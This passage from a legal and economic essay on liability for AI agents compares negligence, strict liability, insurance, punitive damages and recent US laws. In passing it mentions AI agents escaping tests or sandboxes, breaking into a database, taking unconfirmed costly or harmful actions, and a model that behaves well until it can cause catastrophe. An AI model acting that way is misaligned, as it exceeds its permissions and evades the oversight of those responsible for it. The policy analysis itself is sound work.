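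Ramakrishnan's version mostly avoids penalizing developers for monitoring. His tests based on human wrongs and public expectations apply equally to a developer without a monitor. He also considers a test based on the developer's intentions, but it includes intentions that it would be negligent not to have. A developer with an excellent monitor can still win before the jury, which it could not do if a malfunction automatically led to strict liability.

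The malfunction rule does not help a victim whose losses are purely financial, because negligence law rarely protects against those. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. In one of his hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face, a model repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it, and the owner has to spend a lot on investigating and improving security. A court could base the developer's duty on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

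This has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them, although they had lost only money. But Ramakrishnan describes the new duty mainly in terms of releasing agents, so a court would have to extend it to cover an agent that escaped from a test.

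### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The argument from insolvency favored negligence in the warehouse example, but it supports negligence much less when the harm is catastrophic. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. An accident would therefore cost the developer at most $5 billion. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The table gives the cost to society and to the developer under each rule, in millions of dollars.

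| Safety regime | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

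The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society. A strictly liable developer chooses the basic one, because moving to the advanced regime costs another $40 million and reduces its expected liability by only $25 million. Negligence does better if courts require the advanced regime, because the developer can then adopt it for $50 million and avoid liability altogether. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer returns to the basic one, the worst of the three for society, and accepts the risk of bankruptcy.

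Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but with these figures it does so only for the advanced one. The developer can choose the basic regime for a total of $60 million, so it will never pay $200 million to escape liability.

Even the advanced regime depends on fairly predictable courts. Suppose a developer with the basic regime always loses in court, and one with the advanced regime loses with probability r. It will choose the advanced regime only if

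50 + 25 × r < 60,

so r must be below 40%. Ramakrishnan says that under his malfunction rule, a developer would keep a meaningful but small chance of persuading the jury that it took care. A small chance is not enough here, because the developer needs at least a 60% chance of winning. The more his malfunction rule helps victims, the less negligence helps with insolvency.

A developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, and one with more than $30 billion to lose would do so under negligence if courts required it. Several leading AI companies are worth more than either amount, so for them Ramakrishnan's figures understate the effect of both rules. But he also considers a choice between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion, where the more dangerous option earns more. A strictly liable company with less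 than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable option. Under negligence, it would have some reason to choose the safer one if that improved its chances in court.

Compulsory insurance would help up to a point. Trout thinks insurers could cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages. If the law required that much cover on top of the developer's own $5 billion, and premiums reflected the risk, the three regimes would cost a strictly liable developer $260 million, $175 million and $225 million. The developer would choose the advanced regime because it is the cheapest, without having to guess what a court would require.

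*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system modeled on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for critical AI accidents, nobody else would be liable, and a cap would keep the risk insurable. According to the paper, liability on the scale of $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. In Ramakrishnan's example, however, a developer that really could lose $200 billion would take more care by choosing the comprehensive regime.

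### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in lawsuits over what AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which nobody will ever pay. The release also carries a 10% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, such as an agent that escapes and does $50 million of damage before someone stops it. With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay only $5 million. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the expected punitive payment is $1 billion, equal to the expected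 harm from the disaster.

Such an award would be 200 times the compensation, far above what the US Supreme Court normally allows, and would bankrupt a developer with $5 billion. Weil would require developers to carry insurance coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislatures would have to change that rule as well.

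The award also depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is one in a million, the right award is $100 million instead of $10 billion. A court could probably estimate how likely an escaped agent was to damage a particular hospital, but it could hardly estimate how likely the agent was to end civilization.

A developer might also prevent the near misses without making the disaster any less likely. Suppose it can spend $100 million on a fix that stops only the smaller accidents, or $400 million on containment that halves the risk of both the accidents and the disaster. The fix saves it about $1 billion in expected damages and the containment only about $500 million, so it buys the fix, and the risk of disaster stays the same. To address this problem, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of further reducing the smaller harm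 would also have reduced the larger risk.

This condition removes the reward for the narrow fix, but in the example it also removes the punitive damages, leaving the developer no financial reason to buy the containment either. Weil concedes that liability can deter large disasters only when they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. Sandbox escapes by agents fit that description fairly well, since controls that stop a small escape would often stop a large one. But an agent that behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses.

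Developers will respond to punitive damages only if they expect them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore suggests that legislatures announce in advance that strict liability and punitive damages will be available. It also suggests putting part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

### Ball's comparison with electricity

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objects to making developers pay when other people misuse their models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls AI a platform technology on which nearly all other activity will eventually depend. US law largely protects the providers of such technologies from liability for misuse. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody would sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity.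 Ball proposes that government-supervised private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that the law protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

An escaped agent is more like the fire than the misused electricity. Ball thinks Google should pay if it negligently managed an AI data center and an explosion damaged a neighbor's house. His comparison therefore leaves developers responsible for agents that escape the developers' own systems. The comparison also fits misuse imperfectly, because a power company cannot tell what a customer is doing with the current, while a developer can monitor an agent and train it to refuse. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, though he would let judges limit the duty of care to protect useful services.

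Ball also predicts that any liability regime for frontier AI would become strict in practice. This could happen if juries that had just heard about a disaster found every precaution inadequate. Ramakrishnan answers that judges can dismiss weak negligence claims before they reach a jury. If Ball is right anyway, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters less than either Weil or Ramakrishnan believes, and negligence loses its advantage for companies that cannot pay. Ball does accept in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that advocates of liability "have a point" about encouraging safety.

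### Rules set in advance

In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says that they are appearing and that liability cannot be the main safeguard. It may discourage developers from investigating risks, and it cannot deter harm too large for them to pay for. It might even make some developers more reckless, because a company that has caused a disaster and expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose. Such a company may gamble on a riskier model that could earn enough to save it.

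He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent firms or officials checking the work before anyone is hurt. Legislatures could support this with liability. For example, after a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired independent evaluators. A company could also face penalties for lacking a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, which would give every developer a reason to copy the best monitoring in the industry.

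*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil argues that regulators can't set strict rules without agreement on how dangerous AI is, and that no such agreement exists. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because the amount owed depends on the harm that actually occurs. A company also has little reason to do more than a regulation requires, but under strict liability it gains from every precaution worth its cost.

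Weil's argument is persuasive for accidents that developers can pay for, such as most of those an agent might cause in a customer's accounts or a warehouse. It does not solve the problem in the $200 billion example, where liability fails to make the developer adopt the comprehensive regime, which is the best one. A regulator could require that regime without knowing the risks precisely. It costs $150 million more than the advanced regime, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.075 percentage points. In the example it lowers the chance by 0.4 points, more than five times as much, so even a regulator with a poor estimate would probably make the right choice.

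## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

Weil and Ramakrishnan focus mostly on developers, but a developer rarely controls everything that leads to an accident. The developer shapes how the agent behaves, the deployer grants it permissions and monitors it, and in many businesses a separate user instructs it. A rule that makes one of them pay for all the harm gives the other two little reason to be careful.

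### An agent with access to the heating

In a hypothetical case, a company that manages an apartment building buys an agent to answer tenants' repair requests. The task requires access only to email and the repair calendar, but the manager also connects the agent to the building's control system because that is quicker than choosing permissions one by one. In January, a landlord who owns several of the apartments tells the agent to keep costs down while they are empty. The agent turns off the heating, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $100,000 of damage to a neighbor's home downstairs.

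The developer could have made the agent ask before turning off heating in winter. The manager could have denied it access to the control system, though it could still have emailed a contractor to ask for the heating to be turned off. The landlord could have specified a minimum temperature. Suppose the yearly risk without any of these precautions is 10%, so the expected harm is $10,000. The developer's and the manager's precautions cost $1,000 each, the landlord's costs $500, and each halves the remaining risk. All three are worth taking, but the parties will take them only under some liability rules.

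| Rule | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for everything | Developer | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| The manager pays for everything | Manager | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| The landlord pays for everything | Landlord | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Each pays a third | Landlord | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution pays, or the developer if nobody did | All three | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

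Splitting liability equally among the three parties does not help much. Once the landlord has acted, the developer could prevent another $2,500 of harm by taking a precaution that costs $1,000. But the developer's share of the liability would fall by only a third of that harm, $833, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

The rule with the lowest total makes the developer strictly liable and the others liable only for negligence. If the developer and the landlord take care, a manager that skips its own precaution saves $1,000 and takes on $2,500 of expected liability. The rule works only if courts can recognize a careless grant of permissions or a careless instruction. If an employee of the manager gives the careless instruction, the manager normally pays for that too.

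Herbosch gives another reason to hold informed users liable. If only the developer were liable when, for example, a doctor chose to rely on an AI tool knowing its error rate, the developer might withhold a tool that is imperfect but useful.

### Three ways to write the rule

American legislators have written several different answers. The table compares a federal bill with two state laws.

| | AI LEAD Act (federal) | AB 316 (California) | SB 26-189 (Colorado) |
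|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | In force since January 2026 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, distress, and financial or reputational loss | Any harm the victim can already sue over | Unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring or lending |
| Who pays | Mainly the developer | Whoever is liable under existing law | Developer and deployer, according to their fault |
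| Behavior it rewards | Safer design, and buying from developers that can pay | Keeping evidence of what the other parties did | Stating intended uses, and staying within them |

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as introduced. Under the bill, a victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

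A victim alleging a defective design would have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill attaches this requirement to the negligence claim, so courts would have to decide whether it also applies to the strict liability claim. If it does, the strict liability claim would work much like the risk-utility test.

In other respects the bill goes well beyond current product law. Its definition of harm includes purely financial losses, which the European directive leaves out. Its definition of design includes testing, auditing and unexpected behavior, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's complaint that product law handles a developer's testing badly. However, only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could bring claims, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue.

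A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The manager in the heating case probably did neither. Connecting the agent to the heating was careless but not intentional misuse, and a developer that sells an agent with connections to building systems has presumably anticipated their use. The neighbor could still sue the manager for negligence under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. A change that only reduces risk does not count as a modification, so a deployer could add its own monitor without becoming liable as a developer.

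The bill also deals with insolvency in an unusual way, by making the deployer pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claim against any deployer that requests dismissal and did not modify or misuse the system. A prudent deployer would therefore buy from a wealthy developer, which would hurt small start-ups and foreign open-source projects, including those with safe agents.

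### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor signed the law in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

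The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had successfully used the defense that the law bars, and cited one that had tried. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

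The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final version lets defendants present evidence on causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. In the heating case, the developer, the manager and the landlord could not blame the agent, but each could blame the other two. The law therefore gives all three a reason to keep records, but little extra reason to prevent the accident.

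### Colorado's division by fault

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and drops that law's duty of care and required risk management program, the National Law Review reports. The new law covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and government services. Its rule on fault applies only to discrimination lawsuits. The rule would not cover a manager whose agent turned off the heating, but it would cover the same manager if the agent ranked people applying to rent an apartment.

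According to Finnegan, courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Deployers remain liable for their own conduct, including uses the developer did not intend (Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*).

This gives a deployer a good reason to keep an agent to its stated purpose. It gives the developer a reason to state a narrow purpose, but not necessarily to enforce it in software. If the manager uses a repair agent to choose tenants, the developer can cite its documentation and owe nothing. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the manual's limit on suitable roads became evidence against Tesla because the software did not enforce it. The developer of a general chatbot can stay outside the Colorado law if it does not market the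 chatbot for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them.

The law helps deployers with monitoring by requiring developers to tell them about known limitations and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years.

The law creates no new joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one party at fault. Suppose an applicant loses $50,000 and a court finds the manager 80% at fault. If the manager is bankrupt and no other law makes the developer pay the full amount, the applicant gets only the developer's share, $10,000. Under the European directive, a developer that shares liability with others can owe the victim the full amount.

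### Federal proposals to override state law

State laws like these may not last. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to shield developers from lawsuits. *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, from the law firm Proskauer, describes the shield more narrowly, as protection against penalties when third parties use a model unlawfully. On that reading, the shield would not obviously protect the developer in the heating case, since the landlord did nothing unlawful.

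Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and create a role for independent organizations that verify the models' safety (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). For three years, it would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment (Roll Call, 2026). Ordinary negligence and product liability would probably survive, because they do not single out AI. A state law written to make developers strictly liable, like Weil's Rhode Island bill, would be more likely to be overridden.

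*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described Congress as unlikely to act before the November elections. None of these proposals appears to have become law since.

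If Congress shielded developers but not deployers from liability, only the manager in the heating case would have a reason to take care, and the total cost would be $6,000 instead of $3,750. The AI LEAD Act would instead hold developers liable and let states keep stronger protections.

### Indemnities, disclaimers and prices

The parties can move much of the liability by contract, whatever the law provides. Suppose the law makes the developer in the heating case pay for everything, and the developer expects to pay $5,000 a year after adding its confirmation step. It could then offer the manager a $1,500 discount for withholding the control system from the agent. Doing so would cost the manager $1,000 and cut the developer's expected liability by $2,500, so the manager would gain $500 and the developer $1,000. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can check that the manager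 has complied by looking at which accounts the agent uses.

The developer could instead demand an indemnity, a promise by the manager to reimburse it for certain claims. An indemnity for accidents involving systems the task did not need would encourage the manager to narrow the agent's access. But the developer would have no financial reason to build the confirmation step if the indemnity covered every accident.

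Gabison and Xian use the Coase theorem to argue that contracts should allocate liability. According to the theorem, when transaction costs are low, parties will bargain to an efficient arrangement regardless of who is initially liable. They say courts and legislators must clarify who is liable before this bargaining can happen. They also expect AI providers to resist liability, because a provider cannot anticipate how its customers will use an agent and so cannot estimate the risk.

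The neighbor downstairs has no contract with anyone, so a disclaimer in the developer's terms may limit what the manager can recover but does not affect the neighbor's claim. The indemnity also depends on the manager being able to pay, so a developer whose customer is bankrupt bears the whole loss. A small business that clicks "accept" on a large developer's standard terms has little chance to bargain.

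Colorado's law addresses this imbalance by voiding any indemnity that covers a company's own acts of discrimination, as Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* explains. The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of any clause that unreasonably limits a developer's liability to deployers. An indemnity restricted to the manager's own choice of permissions would probably be valid under both.

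### Tsoy's model of a liable model provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) suggests that moving liability up the supply chain may achieve less than legislators hope. In its economic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each company over fees. The companies then add safety training of their own and, finally, decide how much to produce.

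In the basic version, only the companies bear the cost of accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. It may invest too little, since its customers keep part of the benefit after bargaining.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. Safety investment generally rises or falls with the product of two terms, which is

(1 − a − w) × b

without the provider's liability and

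(1 − a − a′ − w) × (b + b′)

with it. Here w is the cost of running the model, a is the cost of production and accidents that no extra training can remove, and b measures how far training can reduce the cost of accidents. The provider's liability adds a′ and b′, the corresponding costs of its own. All of these are per unit of output, on a scale where a customer would pay at most 1 for the first unit.

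With invented values of a = 0.3, w = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the product is 0.010. If liability adds b′ = 0.01 and a′ = 0.05, the product rises to 0.0135 and investment goes up. If a′ is instead 0.2, because the provider must also pay for many accidents that training cannot prevent, the product falls to 0.009 and investment goes down. Investment falls because the extra cost makes the business less profitable, and companies that sell less gain less from each improvement in safety. But output also falls by 40%, so there would still be fewer accidents in total. Shavell's model predicts the same reduction in activity.

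If a legislature instead transfers some of the companies' existing liability to the provider without adding any, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes. Tsoy gets this result by assuming that the provider and each company bargain over the company's safety spending as well as the fee. A provider with thousands of customers on standard terms can hardly negotiate each one's safety spending, so in practice the transfer would probably either increase or reduce safety.

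Other assumptions limit what we can learn about agents from the economic model. It assumes that all companies are alike, that none gains enough from AI to drive out its rivals, and that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. It treats safety as training on more data and leaves out narrower permissions and live monitoring. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice.

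### How mock jurors shift the blame

Laws that divide liability by fault leave the percentages to a judge or jury. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what people do with the share of blame they would like to give the AI system itself. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, about a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deleted set of business files.

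The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript but revised it in very different ways. The last column shows what the company would owe for a $100,000 loss if each party paid only its own share.

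| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant A, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 |
| Participant B, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 |
| Participant C, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 |

Participant A moved the system's whole share to the company, but this was uncommon. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, the victim, the user or both ended up with noticeably more blame than before. That figure falls to 27% without people like Participant B, who only scaled up the other shares in proportion. The lower figure is safer to use, because using the higher one means assuming that the company should absorb all of the system's blame.

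The experiment also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the law, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that businesses can divide liability by contract.

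In a third round, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect payment, and told some participants about rules with sharp thresholds, such as one under which a victim who is at least half at fault gets nothing. Only about 4% of answers under these rules crossed the threshold, compared with 2% in a control group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to reach a company with money. Joint and several liability would help when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves to the victim, whose compensation shrinks with or without it.

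If real juries behave like this, companies will pay for less of the harm than is assumed in the heating case figures, so they will have less reason to control their agents.

### Assigning liability from the agent's logs

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would give courts something firmer than a juror's impression. Under this proposal from June 2026, a court starts with the log of the agent's instructions, plans, approvals and actions, and finds the step that caused the harm. It then asks four questions:

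- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. The log would connect the sponsorship to his goal, but he did not choose that method. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a confirmation step. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent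 unrestricted authority to make payments.

When no logged chain connects a harm to anything a human asked for, Yao calls the case autonomous drift and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect. If the human controlled every step and used the AI as a simple tool, ordinary product law applies.

In the heating case, the log would link the landlord's request to the shutdown and show that the manager had granted access and that nobody had confirmed the action. The developer and the manager would probably share liability. This comes fairly close to the rule with the lowest total cost, although a landlord whose vague instruction caused the harm might pay nothing.

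Yao's proposal would give developers and deployers a strong incentive to monitor their agents, because a missing or selective log would count against whoever controlled the logging. Yao would treat a failure to keep records as evidence of a defective design, which would fill the gap in the European directive's disclosure rules.

A badly chosen method will be hard to distinguish from drift. Almost any action can be connected to a goal as broad as "keep costs down", and a developer that wants to avoid strict liability has a reason to make its agent log a plausible purpose for every step. The contractor comparison is also imperfect, because a human contractor can be sued for their methods and an agent cannot. Making the developer pay instead is a policy choice that does not follow from the comparison. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against real court decisions, and that users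 may come to approve every request out of habit.

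## What cybersecurity shows about lawsuits, records and insurance

Yao's proposal depends on a complete log of what the agent did, but the developer or deployer decides what to record. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer to record less. Companies have faced a similar choice in cybersecurity since the early 2000s, because customers whose data is stolen need the company's own records to show how the hackers got in. Governments also hoped that insurers would make companies more careful about cybersecurity, as some people now hope they will with AI agents.

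### How monitoring helps the plaintiff

Suppose a developer sells clinics an agent that reorders medicines, and a monitor on the developer's servers compares each order with the prescription. In March and again in April, the monitor flags an order for the wrong strength, and staff correct it. In May, nobody reads the alert in time, and a patient takes ten times the right dose. The monitor has prevented two injuries, but the patient's lawyer can use its records to prove that the agent changed the order and that the developer had known about the problem for two months. Without the monitor, three patients might have been hurt, but each would have struggled to show that the agent, rather than a pharmacist, made the mistake.

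Strict liability gives the developer less reason to avoid such records, because the patient no longer has to prove carelessness. The developer pays for accidents caused by a defect whether or not it knew about the earlier alerts, and it saves money by finding the defect early.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is at most a partial solution. Evidence of carelessness still exposes the developer to punitive damages, as in *Benavides*, and tends to make juries award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan objects that compensation for other losses can be far too small to make companies careful.

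Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer. A log showing that the agent changed the order may be most of what the patient needs to win, whereas under negligence the patient would also have to prove that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and log what customers do with it, or publish the model for anyone to download. Publishing makes misuse more likely, but also makes it harder for a victim to show which model the attacker used. The table adds invented figures for an attack that would cost $100 million.

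| | Access through the developer's servers | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the victim can trace it to the model | 90% | 10% |
| Expected harm | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $900,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damages under negligence, if courts consider only the open release careless | $0 | $200,000 |

Strict liability makes the open release, which is more dangerous, $700,000 cheaper. Negligence makes it $200,000 more expensive, but only if courts call an open release careless. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often accept weaker proof of causation from a plaintiff who has strong evidence of carelessness. This could raise the 10% in the table, though it would help a plaintiff who relies only on strict liability less. But developers that earn their money by selling access would probably lose more revenue from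 an open release than they would save on damages.

Negligence suits also benefit the public because plaintiffs have to find out what went on inside the company. Ramakrishnan doubts that much of this benefit would be lost under strict liability, because victims would still want punitive damages. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Punitive damages therefore give plaintiffs a reason to investigate, even though they discourage developers from looking for problems themselves.

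### How lawyers changed the investigation of data breaches

US law lets companies withhold some documents from plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach, companies therefore often use a law firm to hire the forensic investigators who work out how the intruder got in.

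*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects cybersecurity investigations. It draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022, mostly with outside lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

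Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings from 2020, especially *In re Capital One*, that made them doubt whether they could keep such reports confidential. One said that about three quarters of his investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help to shape it. A former investigator described spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also commonly ask investigators to leave out recommendations. One lawyer worried that investigators would list nine improvements, the client would make three, and a later intruder would exploit a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed. Some lawyers also prefer investigators who have never worked for the client, because a court is then more likely to see their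 work as legal help. Those investigators have to learn the client's network while trying to remove the intruder.

The client's technical staff may never receive a written account of what went wrong, which makes it harder to check progress later or to persuade managers to pay for repairs. Lawyers are more willing to allow a report when the client had good security, so the worst failures tend to be the least documented.

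This evidence is people's accounts of their own work, and it does not show that companies suffered more breaches as a result. Still, the lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that makes them look bad, and the investigators confirmed it. *Lessons Lost*, a related paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, supplements 69 interviews with data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to validate the findings.

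The lawyers may also have exaggerated the danger. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms emphasize confidentiality partly to protect their central role. One investigator told them that many emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies connect directly to a law firm.

Fear of lawsuits had much less effect on security work done before a breach. Some lawyers toned down assessments full of red "high-risk" labels, but almost everyone interviewed thought that companies kept testing their defenses, because preventing a breach mattered more to them than avoiding an embarrassing document.

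### What this suggests for agents' logs

An agent's log is more like a company's routine computer records than an investigator's report. Software writes it before anyone knows there will be an accident, and engineers need it to fix faults. The breach study therefore gives little reason to expect developers to stop logging altogether. They might keep the logs for less time, though, because a company can generally delete old records until it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

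The greater risk is to the documents people write after an accident or near miss, such as an explanation of how an agent escaped or a list of recommended repairs. Many of the lawyers in the breach study would have advised OpenAI not to write down its 27 June decision to let the test continue. If OpenAI had followed that advice, other developers would have learned less from the mistake.

When live monitoring software logs an alert, an employee may add a note on why it did or did not matter. The note helps the next person on duty, but in a lawsuit it could show that the company understood the danger and continued anyway. A company worried about such evidence might keep the monitor but tell staff to discuss its alerts by phone.

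Strict liability would probably have helped more with data breaches than it will with agents. A customer whose data were stolen usually wants the investigator's report as proof that the company's security was poor, and strict liability would largely remove the need for that proof. After an accident with an agent, the parties may disagree about whether the agent did anything at all. A strictly liable developer would have less reason to suppress the investigator's report but more reason to log less of what the agent does.

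### Protecting reports and penalizing missing logs

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the response to a cyber incident. It would cover reports and internal discussions whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company could show them to its insurer or regulator without losing the privilege. They would also consider barring plaintiffs from using as evidence any improvements made after a breach, much as federal courts do with safety repairs after an injury.

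In exchange, companies would have to disclose standardized facts about each serious breach, so that plaintiffs and regulators could still hold them accountable. One weakness acknowledged in the proposal is that the company still chooses what to investigate, and it can't disclose an analysis that was never done. The payment card industry deals with this by requiring a certified outside investigator. AI developers could similarly agree to give an independent evaluator access to an agent's logs as soon as an incident comes to light.

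The proposed privilege would not cover anything a company did before the breach, because companies could otherwise hide routine computer logs by involving a consultant in producing them. The same rule would suit AI agents, since a victim could obtain an agent's logs while the developer's frank discussion of them stayed confidential.

A privilege does nothing about logs that never existed. Courts can sometimes hold missing logs against the developer under the European directive, and could do so more widely under Yao's proposal. A fine could have a similar effect. In the warehouse example, a strictly liable company paid $18,000 a batch with narrow permissions, if victims traced half of its accidents, and $25,000 with monitoring that let them trace every accident. If the company had to pay a fine F whenever ammonia leaked and it had no log to show why, it would risk the fine in the 1% of batches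 that end in an untraced accident. It would choose monitoring when

$18,000 + 0.01 × F > $25,000,

so the fine would have to exceed $700,000, not much less than the $1,000,000 loss itself.

Fines work for an ammonia leak because the neighbors notice it. If an agent copies a customer list and no log records it, no one will know there is anything to fine. For hidden harm, somebody has to check the logs in advance, and an insurer could do this.

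### What an insurer could require

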